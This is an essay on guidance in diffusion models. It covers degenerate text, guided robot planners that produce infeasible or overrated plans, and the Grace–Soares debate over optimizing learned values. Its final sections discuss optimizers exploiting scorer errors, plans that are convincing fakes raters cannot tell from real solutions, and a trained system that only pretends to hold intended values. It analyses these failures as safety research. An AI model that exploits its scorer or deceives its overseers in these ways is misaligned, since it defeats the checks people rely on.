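Zhong and colleagues sampled tokens at random, so a search for the most probable text cannot explain the loops in their experiments. Krause and colleagues always chose the most likely token under guidance and added a repetition penalty, so any loops in their text could come from either the guidance or the search. The two causes are also harder to separate at large guidance weights, because when guidance gives one token 98% of the probability, random sampling nearly always picks the token that a search would.

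Perplexity does not reliably show whether guidance caused a text to degrade. It was very high for GeDi's collapsed texts, which contained many improbable words. But Yang and Klein's word-repeating baseline had a perplexity of 33.8, lower than the 37.1 of unguided text, because repeated words are easy to predict. A better test is to set the guidance weight w to 0 and leave everything else unchanged. If the repetition disappears, guidance caused it, and a lower weight or a stricter cutoff should help. If it remains, the cause is the language model or the way the program chooses tokens, and random sampling is the more promising remedy.

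## Guided planners and plans that cannot be carried out

A diffusion model can also generate plans, such as a robot's movements over the next few seconds. Researchers train it on recordings of earlier behaviour and guide it with a learned estimate of future reward. They can test plans more directly than images and text, which they had to judge with other scorers or human raters. A simulated robot can carry out the plan, and researchers can compare the reward it earns with the estimate.

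### Diffuser

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method with a planner called Diffuser. Diffuser learns from a fixed set of recordings without acting in the environment itself, a setting known as offline reinforcement learning. Each recording is a trajectory, a sequence of states (such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints) and actions (such as the forces of its motors). Diffuser treats a trajectory as a table with one column per time step and removes noise from all the columns together, so a desired final state can shape the beginning of the plan.

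Earlier planners usually combined a learned model of how each action changes the state with a program that searched for the best actions. Janner and colleagues point out that the search exploits errors in the model, so its plans often resemble adversarial examples. Their planner, Diffuser, instead draws whole plans from a prior over trajectories. When they used Diffuser only as a model of the robot's motion inside an ordinary search program, the results were no better than random.

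A second network guides Diffuser by predicting a trajectory's return, or total reward. It is a noise-aware scorer, trained on trajectories with noise added. Its gradient shifts each denoising step as in classifier guidance, so in theory the plans follow the prior tilted toward higher predicted return. The robot carries out only the first action and then makes a new plan from the state it reaches. Janner and colleagues used w = 0.1 on most tasks and 0.0001 on one, but these weights are not comparable with those for images.

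Diffuser, a guided planner, averaged 77.5 across nine sets of recordings of simulated running robots, on a scale where 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. Direct imitation of the recordings averaged 51.9, and the best earlier method averaged 78.9.

### Impossible plans and overrated plans

A plan can disappoint because it breaks physical constraints, for example by passing through a wall. It can also be feasible but worth less than the scorer predicted. To separate the two, define the planned return as the reward that the planned states and actions would earn if they all happened. Then

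predicted − achieved = (predicted − planned) + (planned − achieved)

The difference between the predicted and planned returns is the scorer's error. The achieved return differs from the planned return because events do not follow the plan.

Suppose a robot has 100 steps and earns one point for each step it spends at a goal behind a wall. Going around the wall takes 60 steps and earns 40 points. A plan that goes straight through the wall takes 20 steps and has a planned return of 80, but a robot that follows it gets stuck and earns nothing. Even a scorer that rates the planned states perfectly scores this plan 40 points higher. If 1% of unguided plans go through the wall and the rest go around it, the tilted distribution contains 36% such plans at w = 0.1 and 97% at w = 0.2. The reward contains no information about walls, so only the prior can keep plans from going through them.

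*Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) isolates the scorer's error with an example. A robot on a line can always step left or right, and it chooses the step with the higher estimated value. The errors in these estimates grow in proportion to the distance from the goal. If their standard deviation is 10% of the distance, the robot steps the wrong way 8% of the time when the goal is 10 steps away and 44% of the time when it is 100 steps away. *DPDP* (2026) also notes that value estimates become less reliable over longer horizons and with sparser rewards.

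Chance can make a feasible plan look too good even when the scorer is perfect. Suppose one action always earns 5 points, while another earns 10 points a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. If the recordings contain both actions equally often, 94% of the plans at w = 1 include the gamble and show it succeeding. The predicted return is 10 points, but the gamble earns 1 on average. The tilt changes the outcome as well as the action, although the robot controls only the action. Janner and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that each action has only one possible result.

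A gap between predicted and achieved return does not by itself mean that the guidance is too strong. Suppose all plans are feasible, their true returns have a standard deviation of 10, and the scorer adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 5. If both are normally distributed, exact sampling with guidance weight w raises the average predicted return by 125·w and the average true return by 100·w. The gap grows by 25·w even though the plans keep improving. A fall in the achieved return is a better sign that the guidance is too strong.

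### Raising the weight

None of these studies reports predicted and achieved returns side by side at several weights. Zhang and colleagues come closest, because they vary the weight and measure both feasibility and success. Their planner generates a subgoal, a state that the robot should reach within a fixed number of steps, and a separate controller tries to get there. Classifier-free guidance pulls the subgoal towards the final goal without an explicit return estimate. However, they prove that, with exact models, the ratio behind this guidance is proportional to the subgoal's value under the recorded behaviour. The weight therefore amplifies an implicit value estimate.

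The trained models stayed fixed, and only the guidance weight w changed. In AntMaze-Giant, a four-legged robot crosses a large maze, and in Scene-Play, a robot arm handles several objects.

| Task | w | Valid subgoals | Valid and reached | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze-Giant | 1 | 100.0% | 68.8% | 46.0% |
| AntMaze-Giant | 3 | 100.0% | 62.1% | 69.2% |
| AntMaze-Giant | 5 | 98.8% | 51.6% | 56.4% |
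| AntMaze-Giant | 10 | 96.9% | 40.6% | 27.0% |
| Scene-Play | 1 | 98.0% | 92.4% | 35.6% |
| Scene-Play | 3 | 96.5% | 90.7% | 50.4% |
| Scene-Play | 5 | 94.5% | 86.6% | 62.6% |
| Scene-Play | 10 | 84.4% | 45.3% | 35.2% |

Moderate guidance raises success even though the robot reaches fewer of its subgoals, presumably because the ones it does reach bring it closer to the goal. At w = 10, success falls below its level at w = 1 on both tasks. In the maze, only 3% of the subgoals at w = 10 are invalid states, but another 56% are valid states that the robot fails to reach. These may be too far away to reach in the time allowed, or too unlike the subgoals the controller trained on. The subgoals also move farther from the recorded data as w rises, especially in Scene-Play, where the distance measure grows from 1.8 to 3.7.

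### Detecting impossible plans

*Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2023) describes how to detect infeasible plans by adding noise to a finished plan and letting the diffusion model remove it. The restoration gap is the average distance between the original plan and the restored one. A feasible plan should come back nearly unchanged, but the model has not learned to restore a path through a wall. In a large simulated maze, plans that crossed walls tended to have larger gaps.

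They then trained a network to predict the gap and used its gradient to steer plans towards smaller gaps. In the large maze, the score rose from 123.5 to 135.4. On tasks in which a robot arm stacks blocks, the average rose from 48.8 to 58.2. The largest gain on the running tasks was from 58.5 to 82.5, for a one-legged robot called Hopper. This gain is less certain, because Janner and colleagues had reported 74.3 for Diffuser on the same recordings.

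The gap predictor is also a scorer, so guidance can exploit it. As Lee and colleagues increased the planning budget, the predictor began to produce adversarial plans and performance fell. They then penalized plans for which a few isolated moves dominate the prediction, and the large-maze score rose further, to 143.9.

Impossible plans also occur without reward guidance. In *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, Lee and Choi (2025) gave Diffuser only a start and a goal in the large maze. They counted the start–goal pairs for which at least one plan crossed a wall, and compared Diffuser with two remedies.

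| Plans per pair | Diffuser | With a penalty for walls | With LoMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 49% | 35% |
| 20 | 62% | 54% | 35% |
| 30 | 66% | 61% | 38% |

If every plan had the same chance of crossing a wall, 50% with 10 plans would imply 88% with 30. The measured 66% suggests that the failures are concentrated in certain start–goal pairs. *Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree* (2024) attributes unreliable plans to the randomness of sampling.

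Lee and Choi's remedy is LoMAP. At each step, it finds the recorded trajectories most similar to the one-step clean estimate and adds noise to them to match the current noise level. It then removes any part of the plan that lies outside the main directions in which these trajectories vary. Like the autoencoder method for images, this projects the plan towards the data, but it needs no additional network.

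Lee and Choi trace infeasible guided plans to the return predictor. As in image guidance, the predictor averages over the clean plans that could lie behind a noisy one before the guidance weight w is applied, when it should average afterwards. If the returns of those plans are normally distributed with variance v, the predictor omits a term of w²v/2, which quadruples when the weight doubles. Lee and Choi also argue that the resulting gradient error can grow with the square root of the plan's dimension, but their proof is flawed. It requires a quantity to have a positive mean, but that mean is 1 minus the expected return, which is negative when the expected return exceeds 1.

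An inexact gradient also does not necessarily point towards impossible plans. The gradient of an ideal return predictor, like that of an ideal noise-aware classifier, combines differences between plausible plans, but combining two feasible plans can produce an impossible one. For example, the average of a route to the left of an obstacle and a route to the right goes through the obstacle. LoMAP does not exclude such averages if the similar trajectories include both routes, which may be why a third of the pairs still had a plan that crossed a wall.

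LoMAP nevertheless raised the large-maze score from 123.0 to 151.9. On the running tasks, which do use return guidance, the average rose from 77.5 to 82.8. Lee and Choi also compared each planned state with the one the true simulator would produce, and found that LoMAP reduced the squared error by 8 to 39%. Larger reductions in error did not consistently bring larger gains in return, so physical consistency is evidently only part of what makes a plan succeed. With medium-quality recordings, the error for a two-legged walker fell by 26% but its score rose by only 0.3, while the error for Hopper fell by about 13% and its score rose by 19.4.

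### Generating plans and choosing among them

An alternative to guidance is to generate many unguided plans and carry out the one with the highest predicted return. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, a study of more than 6,000 trained models. Selecting from unguided plans was best overall in the maze tasks, while classifier-free guidance was slightly better in a simulated kitchen. They also compared the approaches on tasks where a robot hand opens a door, hammers a nail, turns a pen or moves a ball. The table averages their scores on these tasks separately for recordings of an expert and for a mixture of human demonstrations and imitations of them.

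| Method | Expert recordings | Mixed recordings | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 105.5 | 16.3 | 60.9 |
| Classifier guidance | 107.4 | 16.6 | 62.0 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 111.7 | 23.8 | 67.7 |
| Selection | 115.4 | 23.6 | 69.5 |

Lu and colleagues suggest that selection works better when the recordings contain many near-optimal trajectories. The table fits this, since selection beats classifier-free guidance only on the expert recordings. Lu and colleagues tuned the weight for both kinds of guidance, so a badly chosen weight is unlikely to explain the result. For classifier-free guidance they also had to tune the target return, because always setting it to the normalised value of 1 could lead to unrealistic or unstable plans.

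As with images, selection rarely finds outputs that are very rare under the prior. But a kind of plan that makes up 1% of the prior appears among 50 candidates about 40% of the time. If it has the highest predicted return, the robot will choose it. Selection also favours plans whose returns the scorer overestimates. If 50 feasible plans are equally good and the scorer's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 5 points, the chosen plan earns on average about 11 points less than predicted.

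Lu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies*, therefore rate feasibility separately from value. Their method, SAGE, learns from the recordings to predict how each action changes an internal representation of the state. For every candidate plan, it measures how far the first few planned states depart from these predictions. It discards the least consistent plans, subtracts a penalty from the predicted returns of the others and picks the best. When the researchers shuffled the actions in a short stretch of a real recording, the measure rose sharply there. SAGE improved performance on running, navigation and manipulation tasks. However, it can still select a feasible plan whose predicted return is inflated.

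### What a prior over trajectories can prevent

Zhang and colleagues' experiment is direct evidence that strong guidance produces plans the robot cannot carry out. Strong guidance probably also favours feasible plans with inflated returns, as the calculations predict, but these experiments do not measure that effect separately.

A good prior can prevent the physical failures. No robot in the recorded data walks through a wall, so an exact prior gives such plans zero probability at every guidance weight. Learned priors still produce some wall-crossing plans, even without reward guidance, but better models and projections can bring them closer to an exact prior. Even an exact prior prevents these failures only if the sampler doesn't generate plans that have zero probability under it.

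The prior offers much less protection against plans that are feasible but scored too highly, because these can be ordinary behaviour in the recordings. Such plans can dominate the samples at a modest guidance weight even if the prior is perfect, as with the people added to landscapes. Expert recordings help by making poor plans rarer. Feasibility alone therefore cannot settle the dispute over whether such planners would be safe.

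Staying close to the recordings also causes problems when the task is new. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) reports that pretrained planners favour familiar trajectories over new combinations of behaviour. When given an intermediate goal that their training had not covered, the planners often produced poor or impossible routes.

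## What these failures show about optimizing learned values

In 2022, image generators became evidence in a dispute about whether an AI could safely act on values learned from people. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questioned several steps in the argument that superhuman AI would probably lead to catastrophe. One step is that human values are fragile, so an AI with slightly different values would create a future people would find almost worthless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued for this in 2009 with examples in which an AI lacks a single value. For instance, an AI that learned everything people want except variety might repeat one perfect moment forever.

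Grace replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose no longer looks normal. Yet models trained on photographs do not leave out noses. A child drawing from memory might make that mistake, just as someone writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. As evidence, Grace showed eight unselected portraits from the website This Person Does Not Exist. She had once seen a face made of neon green goo there, but expected that developers could make such failures rare. She thought an AI that learned her values as well as models learn faces might carry them out better than she does.

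Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, answered that the test is whether the "maximally-facelike image looks human", meaning the image that a learned face rating scores highest out of all possible images. Ordinary samples instead show that a model has learned what faces usually look like.

### Average errors and worst errors

Grace and Soares were talking about different kinds of error. Suppose a learned rating is never wrong by more than δ for any outcome. Picking the top-rated outcome then loses at most 2δ compared with picking the best one. The top-rated outcome's true value is at least its rating minus δ, and its rating is at least as high as the best outcome's rating, which is at most δ below that outcome's true value. With this guarantee, a system could optimize the rating without limit.

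A small average error gives no such guarantee. In the earlier example, a region with a prior probability of one in a million is overrated by 2. The average error over the prior is two millionths, but the top-rated output still lies in that region.

Grace is right that sensitivity to a missing value does not imply sensitivity to small errors. Suppose the value of a future is the geometric mean of the amounts spent on ten goods out of a fixed budget, so equal spending is best. An AI that leaves out one good spends nothing on it, and the value drops to zero. An AI that weights five goods 10% too high and the other five 10% too low divides the budget slightly wrong but still reaches 99.5% of the best possible value. But neither case resembles a rating that is accurate on every future people have examined and badly wrong about some future nobody has thought of.

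The portraits cannot rule out errors of that kind, because they are samples from a learned distribution of faces and do not maximize anything. The website used StyleGAN, a generator trained against a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. In the online discussion, one commenter set all of a StyleGAN's random inputs to zero, their most probable value, and got a normal face. This maximizes the probability of the inputs, but not necessarily the probability of the image or its rating as a face. For diffusion models, Karczewski and colleagues found that the images with the highest density were cartoons and blurry pictures.

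### From guidance failures to dangerous AI

The failures of strong guidance support Soares's side if four claims hold:

1. A learned scorer makes large errors on some outputs unlike its training data.
2. The harder a system optimizes the rating, the more of these outputs it produces.
3. The top-rated outputs are therefore bad.
4. An AI pursuing learned values would optimize its rating that hard.

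There is plenty of evidence that scorers make large errors away from their training data. Classifiers trained on clean images guess at random on noisy ones, and imperceptible changes to an image can raise its rating. The best objection is that better training can reduce these errors. Shen and colleagues' classifier, trained to resist adversarial attacks, produced a vivid bird even without a diffusion model. An ordinary classifier failed this test, which is close to the one Soares proposed. Grace also expects more data to bring learned values closer to the real ones.

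More ordinary data would help only slowly, because a million random examples still have a 37% chance of including none from a region with a probability of one in a million. Training against attacks finds errors faster, but it covers only the attacks that someone thought to generate. Optimists could better argue that a scorer may not need to withstand every attack, since people's values guide them reasonably well even though swindlers can fool them. Whether that argument works depends on how hard the AI searches for outputs that its scorer overrates.

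The link between harder optimization and errors also has exceptions, so it is not a general law. True quality can keep rising with the guidance weight if the scorer's errors are independent of true quality, as in Kwa and colleagues' result. Highly rated ordinary outputs can also remain more likely than an overrated region at every weight. But real errors are seldom independent of what the scorer measures, and a larger search finds rarer errors. A batch of 200 random samples almost never contains anything from our one-in-a-million region, but a batch of a million does 63% of the time.

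A search can end in an output that is overrated but still excellent, and even the best one available. In the earlier planning example with independent errors, the predictions were too optimistic but the plans kept improving.

The output is bad when false value competes with real value for the same resources. Suppose each unit of a budget is worth 1 if spent on real goods and nothing if spent on some other activity, but the scorer assigns that activity a value of c per unit. If c is 0.99, a maximizer spends everything on real goods and the error does no harm. If c is 1.01, it spends everything on the worthless activity and produces no value. A similar competition occurs in image guidance, because a patch of pixels that forms a meaningless texture cannot also show part of a dog. The arithmetic shows only that a small change in the error can have a very large effect. How often learned ratings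 contain such errors has to be measured.

### Would an AI optimize that hard?

Grace's best objection to the argument concerns the last claim, that an AI would optimize its rating this hard. An AI can work towards a goal without being a utility maximizer, which always takes the action it rates highest. She describes a range of systems that starts with a thermostat, continues with one that also controls the windows intelligently, and has near its other end one that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. A system made of very many fixed responses might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for strange new ways to make it tidier.

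She argues on economic grounds that customers will avoid systems that optimize too hard if they tend to cause damage. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She concedes that the market would probably choose more goal-directedness than is good for society, because some of the harm would fall on other people. The goals may also be short-term. Someone who cares only about winning their current chess game has no reason to gather resources.

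Critics answered that strong optimization helps with difficult tasks. Tree search, which examines many possible sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising ones, is good at finding a rare winning move among many losing ones. It also finds plans that appear to succeed only because its model of the world is wrong. Reinforcement learning applies similar optimization pressure during training, and it readily exploits preference scorers in image generation. A developer who wants results beyond human ability therefore has a reason to optimize the ratings this strongly.

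Another criticism is that a very capable AI would surely learn what people value, much as it would learn chemistry, but might not act on that knowledge. This makes the examples of both faces and guidance less relevant. Grace discusses a version of this problem in which training accidentally produces a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values. Its real values could then be arbitrarily far from the training examples, even if it had an accurate model of human values. Guidance experiments cannot test whether a system would act on what it has learned, because the developer connects the scorer directly to the sampler.

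### Sampling instead of maximizing

Defenders of Grace's analogy said that Soares had misdescribed modern generators, because a guided diffusion model draws samples rather than searching for the highest-rated image. They accepted that relying almost entirely on the scorer produces garbage like that of DeepDream, an early program that altered pictures to strengthen the patterns a classifier had learned to detect. But they considered this just a bad setting, which a user could fix by lowering the guidance weight.

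Both descriptions fit the tilted distribution, which gives ordinary conditional sampling at w = 1 and approaches the image Soares asked about as w grows without limit. The disagreement is therefore more about where on this scale a useful and competitive AI would operate than about diffusion models.

There is a mathematical reason to prefer sampling. If guidance makes no output more than M times as probable as it was under the prior, then

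average error under guidance ≤ M × average error under the prior

since each output's error counts at most M times as much as before. With an average error of two millionths and M = 1,000, the average error among guided outputs is at most 0.002. At M = 1,000,000 the bound is 2, which is the full excess rating of the overrated region. A prior thus turns the kind of accuracy that Grace points to, accuracy on typical cases, into protection at moderate weights, and this protection fades as the weight rises.

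A quantilizer, a design from the AI safety literature, uses the same bound. It draws at random from, say, the top-rated 1% of the prior's outputs, so no output becomes more than 100 times as probable. If one in a million ordinary human plans is disastrous, at most one in 10,000 of the selected plans is, however bad the scorer is. One objection is that some dangerous plans are not rare enough under a prior of human behaviour. A person might well try to build an unrestricted optimizer, for example.

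Picking the best-rated of many samples and optimizing the starting noise both use extra computation to optimize harder against the scorer, and developers use both methods. Running the same sampler with more steps does not, because it changes the numerical accuracy but not the guidance weight. Defenders' claim that no amount of optimization power at generation time would make a diffusion model maximize a face rating is therefore true of adding steps but false of the other two methods.

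### Retraining the scorer

Some critics pointed out that if the discriminator in a system like StyleGAN stops learning, the generator eventually learns to exploit a defect in it and produces pictures that look obviously wrong to a person. Defenders asked why anyone would stop training the discriminator, since developers can keep improving it along with the generator, and can do so in simulation before the system acts in the real world.

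Guidance can help expose the scorer's errors. A developer checking random unguided samples would hardly ever see the overrated region. At w = 5, about 20 in every thousand outputs come from it, and the rest are still ordinary. Someone labelling a thousand guided samples would probably notice the error and could train the scorer to correct it before raising the weight further. The higher weight may then expose a different error, and the errors may never run out, but each round of labelling goes to the outputs that matter most.

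Retraining the generator without correcting the scorer has the opposite effect. Suppose a developer samples from the tilted distribution at weight w and trains a new prior to reproduce those samples, then repeats the process. After k rounds with exact training, the distribution is

p(x)·exp(k·w·r(x))

up to a constant. With w = 1, a setting that looks perfectly safe, the overrated region makes up 55% of the outputs after seven rounds. One defender proposed retraining a planner on its own simulated plans so that it could learn new behaviour, and acknowledged that this would bias it increasingly towards the scorer's targets. The calculation shows how quickly this bias can use up the prior's protection.

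The critics' main worry about retraining is that someone must supply correct labels. An AI acting in the world would meet situations for which no ratings existed, so in practice its scorer would not be updated there. Defenders can reply that the AI need not act immediately, since developers could spend far longer generating and checking plans than carrying them out. How much this helps depends on whether the checkers can recognise a bad plan.

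### Typicality and quality

Learning what typical cases look like is easier than building a rating that withstands optimization. Critics argued, for example, that someone who wants a really good essay has little use for a model that writes typical ones, and needs a reliable way to tell how good an essay is. Defenders replied that a classifier that recognises good essays can't write one by itself, because it doesn't capture most of what makes a string of words readable. In their view, a useful system has to sample from essays that are both plausible and good.

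This is a fair correction, but the critics can still argue that the prior protects against strange outputs by giving up some quality for typicality. With faces, little quality is lost because good pictures of faces are typical ones, but the best plans or futures might look very strange by present standards.

Suppose a kind of plan makes an unusual choice at each of twelve points, and the prior gives each of these choices one chance in ten, so the kind has a prior probability of 10⁻¹². In the tilted distribution at w = 5, these plans need a rating 5.5 higher than ordinary plans to be as common as them. If their advantage is only 2, they appear about twice in a hundred million samples. Raising w to about 14 would make them as common as ordinary plans, but plans from our one-in-a-million overrated region, with the same advantage of 2, would be a million times more common than either.

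The formula uses only prior probability and rating, so it treats an excellent unusual plan the same as a bad one that is equally rare and equally rated. A low weight keeps out both. The same problem arises in any method that stays close to past outputs by limiting how much more probable each one can become, whether or not the method uses diffusion.

Defenders replied that the prior need not be a record of what people have done. A planner could learn its prior from simulations in a model of the world, which would include many actions that no person has thought of. People also seem to have little trouble planning for unfamiliar futures. But a prior over physically possible events puts no special restriction on harmful plans, whereas a prior over human behaviour rules out more kinds of harm along with more kinds of progress. The calculation above suggests that no prior can fully provide both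 openness to new plans and protection against harm, unless it separates good unusual plans from bad ones in some way that the rating does not.

Some of the damage in images has little to do with this trade-off, because it comes from samplers that overshoot the tilted distribution. A better sampler could remove that damage without making the outputs more typical, so not every oversaturated image is evidence about learned values.

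### Drawing faces without having seen any

One critic applied the point about typicality to a hypothetical diffusion model trained on every kind of image except those containing faces, then guided towards faces by a classifier. The critic predicted that getting good faces this way would be fiddly or impossible and that the results would look weird and nightmarish.

For an exact model of the remaining images, the prediction follows from the formula. Faces have zero prior probability, so they have zero probability at every weight. A learned model would give them some tiny probability, say 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and would know other things that resemble faces. Suppose dolls and statues stay in the training data, making up one image in 10,000, and an accurate classifier gives them a 90% probability of being a face and gives real faces 99%. Real faces then overtake the dolls only when

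w > ln(10⁹⁶) / ln(0.99/0.90) ≈ 2,300

At any ordinary guidance weight, the user would get dolls, perhaps very good ones. If the experimenters removed the dolls too, the user would get the next closest thing.

Experiments on rare classes resemble this test but don't fully carry it out. Training-free guidance towards rare bird species mostly failed, which fits the word "fiddly". One-step guidance also mostly failed when Wallace and colleagues tried to place a particular dog in a new scene. Guided planners had similar trouble with intermediate goals their training had not covered.

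None of these experiments removed a whole category from the training data. A model trained on few images of one bird species has still been trained on feathers, beaks and thousands of other birds, so generating that species should be much easier than generating faces with no faces in the training data. But Wallace and colleagues' method, DOODL, succeeded with the dog more often while using the same generator. Part of the difficulty with rare targets therefore lies in the sampler, and these results don't support the word "impossible".

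If the no-faces experiment failed, that would be evidence that a scorer cannot supply knowledge that the prior lacks. It would not show that the classifier was faulty, because the calculation above assumes an accurate classifier and exact sampling and still gives dolls. If the experiment succeeded, the network would have combined what it learned about eyes, skin and heads from other pictures into something absent from its training data, which would weaken the claim that a prior limits a system to familiar outcomes.

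### The realistic picture of the wrong thing

Defenders thought grotesque images were the wrong thing to worry about. They compared a nightmarish face to a plan that cannot work, which is useless but not dangerous. The dangerous failure, in their view, would be a flawless photograph of a corpse when the user had asked for a happy person. This happens when the scorer is too weak to tell the two apart, so their remedy was a better scorer.

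A prior does not prevent this. Suppose a user asks for a picture of someone asleep. Sleeping people make up 1% of the prior and corpses 0.1%, and the scorer gives both the same score. As the guidance weight w rises and other pictures drop out, the share of corpses rises to 9% and stays there. If corpses score higher by 0.5, perhaps because they lie very still, they outnumber sleeping people once w passes 4.6. At w = 10 they make up 94% of the pictures, and improving the generator makes them look more convincing.

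An unworkable plan is not always harmless, either. A robot that plans to go through a wall still drives into it, and one that replans after every action may follow a series of such plans for some time. Strong guidance also does not make every plan impossible, since most of the subgoals that Zhang and colleagues' robot missed in the maze were valid positions.

With plans, a better scorer may also be hard to get. People can recognise a face almost perfectly by looking at a picture, but to judge a plan they have to predict its consequences, and even a finished outcome can look better than it is. Critics gave the example of a Potemkin village, a row of fake fronts built to impress a visitor. If real solutions to a hard problem have a prior probability of one in a million, convincing fakes have a probability of one in 10,000, and raters cannot tell them apart, then 99% of the highly rated plans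 are fakes. Changing the guidance weight does not alter this ratio, and neither does adding raters with the same blind spot.

An AI can produce Potemkin villages without trying to deceive people, though one defender asked why it would. Fakes win because they are easier to find than real solutions, and the ratio of fakes to real solutions rises as problems get harder. Better evaluation reduces the share of fakes that pass. If inspectors could detect 99.9% of the fakes, the undetected ones would be only a tenth as common as real solutions. This failure therefore supports both the defenders' view that the scorer is the part to improve and the critics' view that improving it is the hard part.

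### Differences between images and actions

The comparison between guidance and an AI acting on learned values has several weaknesses, and they do not all favour the same side.

In most guidance experiments the scorer stays fixed while the sampler optimizes against it, which makes the failures look worse than they would in a system whose developers kept correcting the scorer. Defenders of optimizing learned values also argued that recognition has so far been easier than generation, since programs classified images very well long before they could draw realistic ones. If the same is true of plans, people might be able to train a good judge of plans before anyone can build a dangerous planner. The image case is only modest evidence for this, because a person can label an image from the image alone, but judging a plan requires information outside it.

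Errors in pictures are also easy to see. A developer immediately notices an oversaturated sky or a goldfinch made of noise. We therefore learn most from the experiments about failures that people would catch anyway, and much less about convincing fakes.

Mistakes in image generation also do almost no harm. A model that draws one bad face in a million is excellent, and developers can use each bad face to improve it. An AI that makes a million important decisions with the same error rate has a 63% chance of making at least one serious mistake. Critics concluded that good average performance is not enough when a single mistake could be irreversible. A more optimistic participant answered that an AI that gets one decision in a million wrong would still be much better than the one many people fear, whose every action serves a terrible goal.

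These positions are closer than they sound. An isolated mistake does limited damage if other people or systems can respond to it, and Grace notes that incentives make even quite malicious people behave acceptably most of the time. She expects incentives to work less well on more capable systems. The chance of recovery therefore matters as much as the error rate, but image experiments measure only the error rate.

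Grace also doubts that values must match exactly. People's values differ even after long reflection, so letting an AI with values in the human range decide the future would be no worse, on average, than letting some other person decide it. Anyone who believes that every small difference becomes disastrous under extreme optimization should be just as worried about other people with enough power. The 2δ bound supports her argument for values that are close everywhere, but it doesn't cover an AI whose values only appear to fall within the human range because nobody has tested them on unusual futures.

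Finally, a person chooses the guidance weight, looks at a few pictures and lowers the weight if they are ugly. The argument that a large weight is just a bad setting depends on someone being there to correct it. An AI that plans for itself might have no such number to adjust, since the pressure on its ratings would come from how many plans it compares, how long it was trained and how often its developers selected the best-performing version. Where a weight does exist, retraining the scorer can change its effect. If the spread of the ratings doubles, a weight of 5 does what 10 did before.
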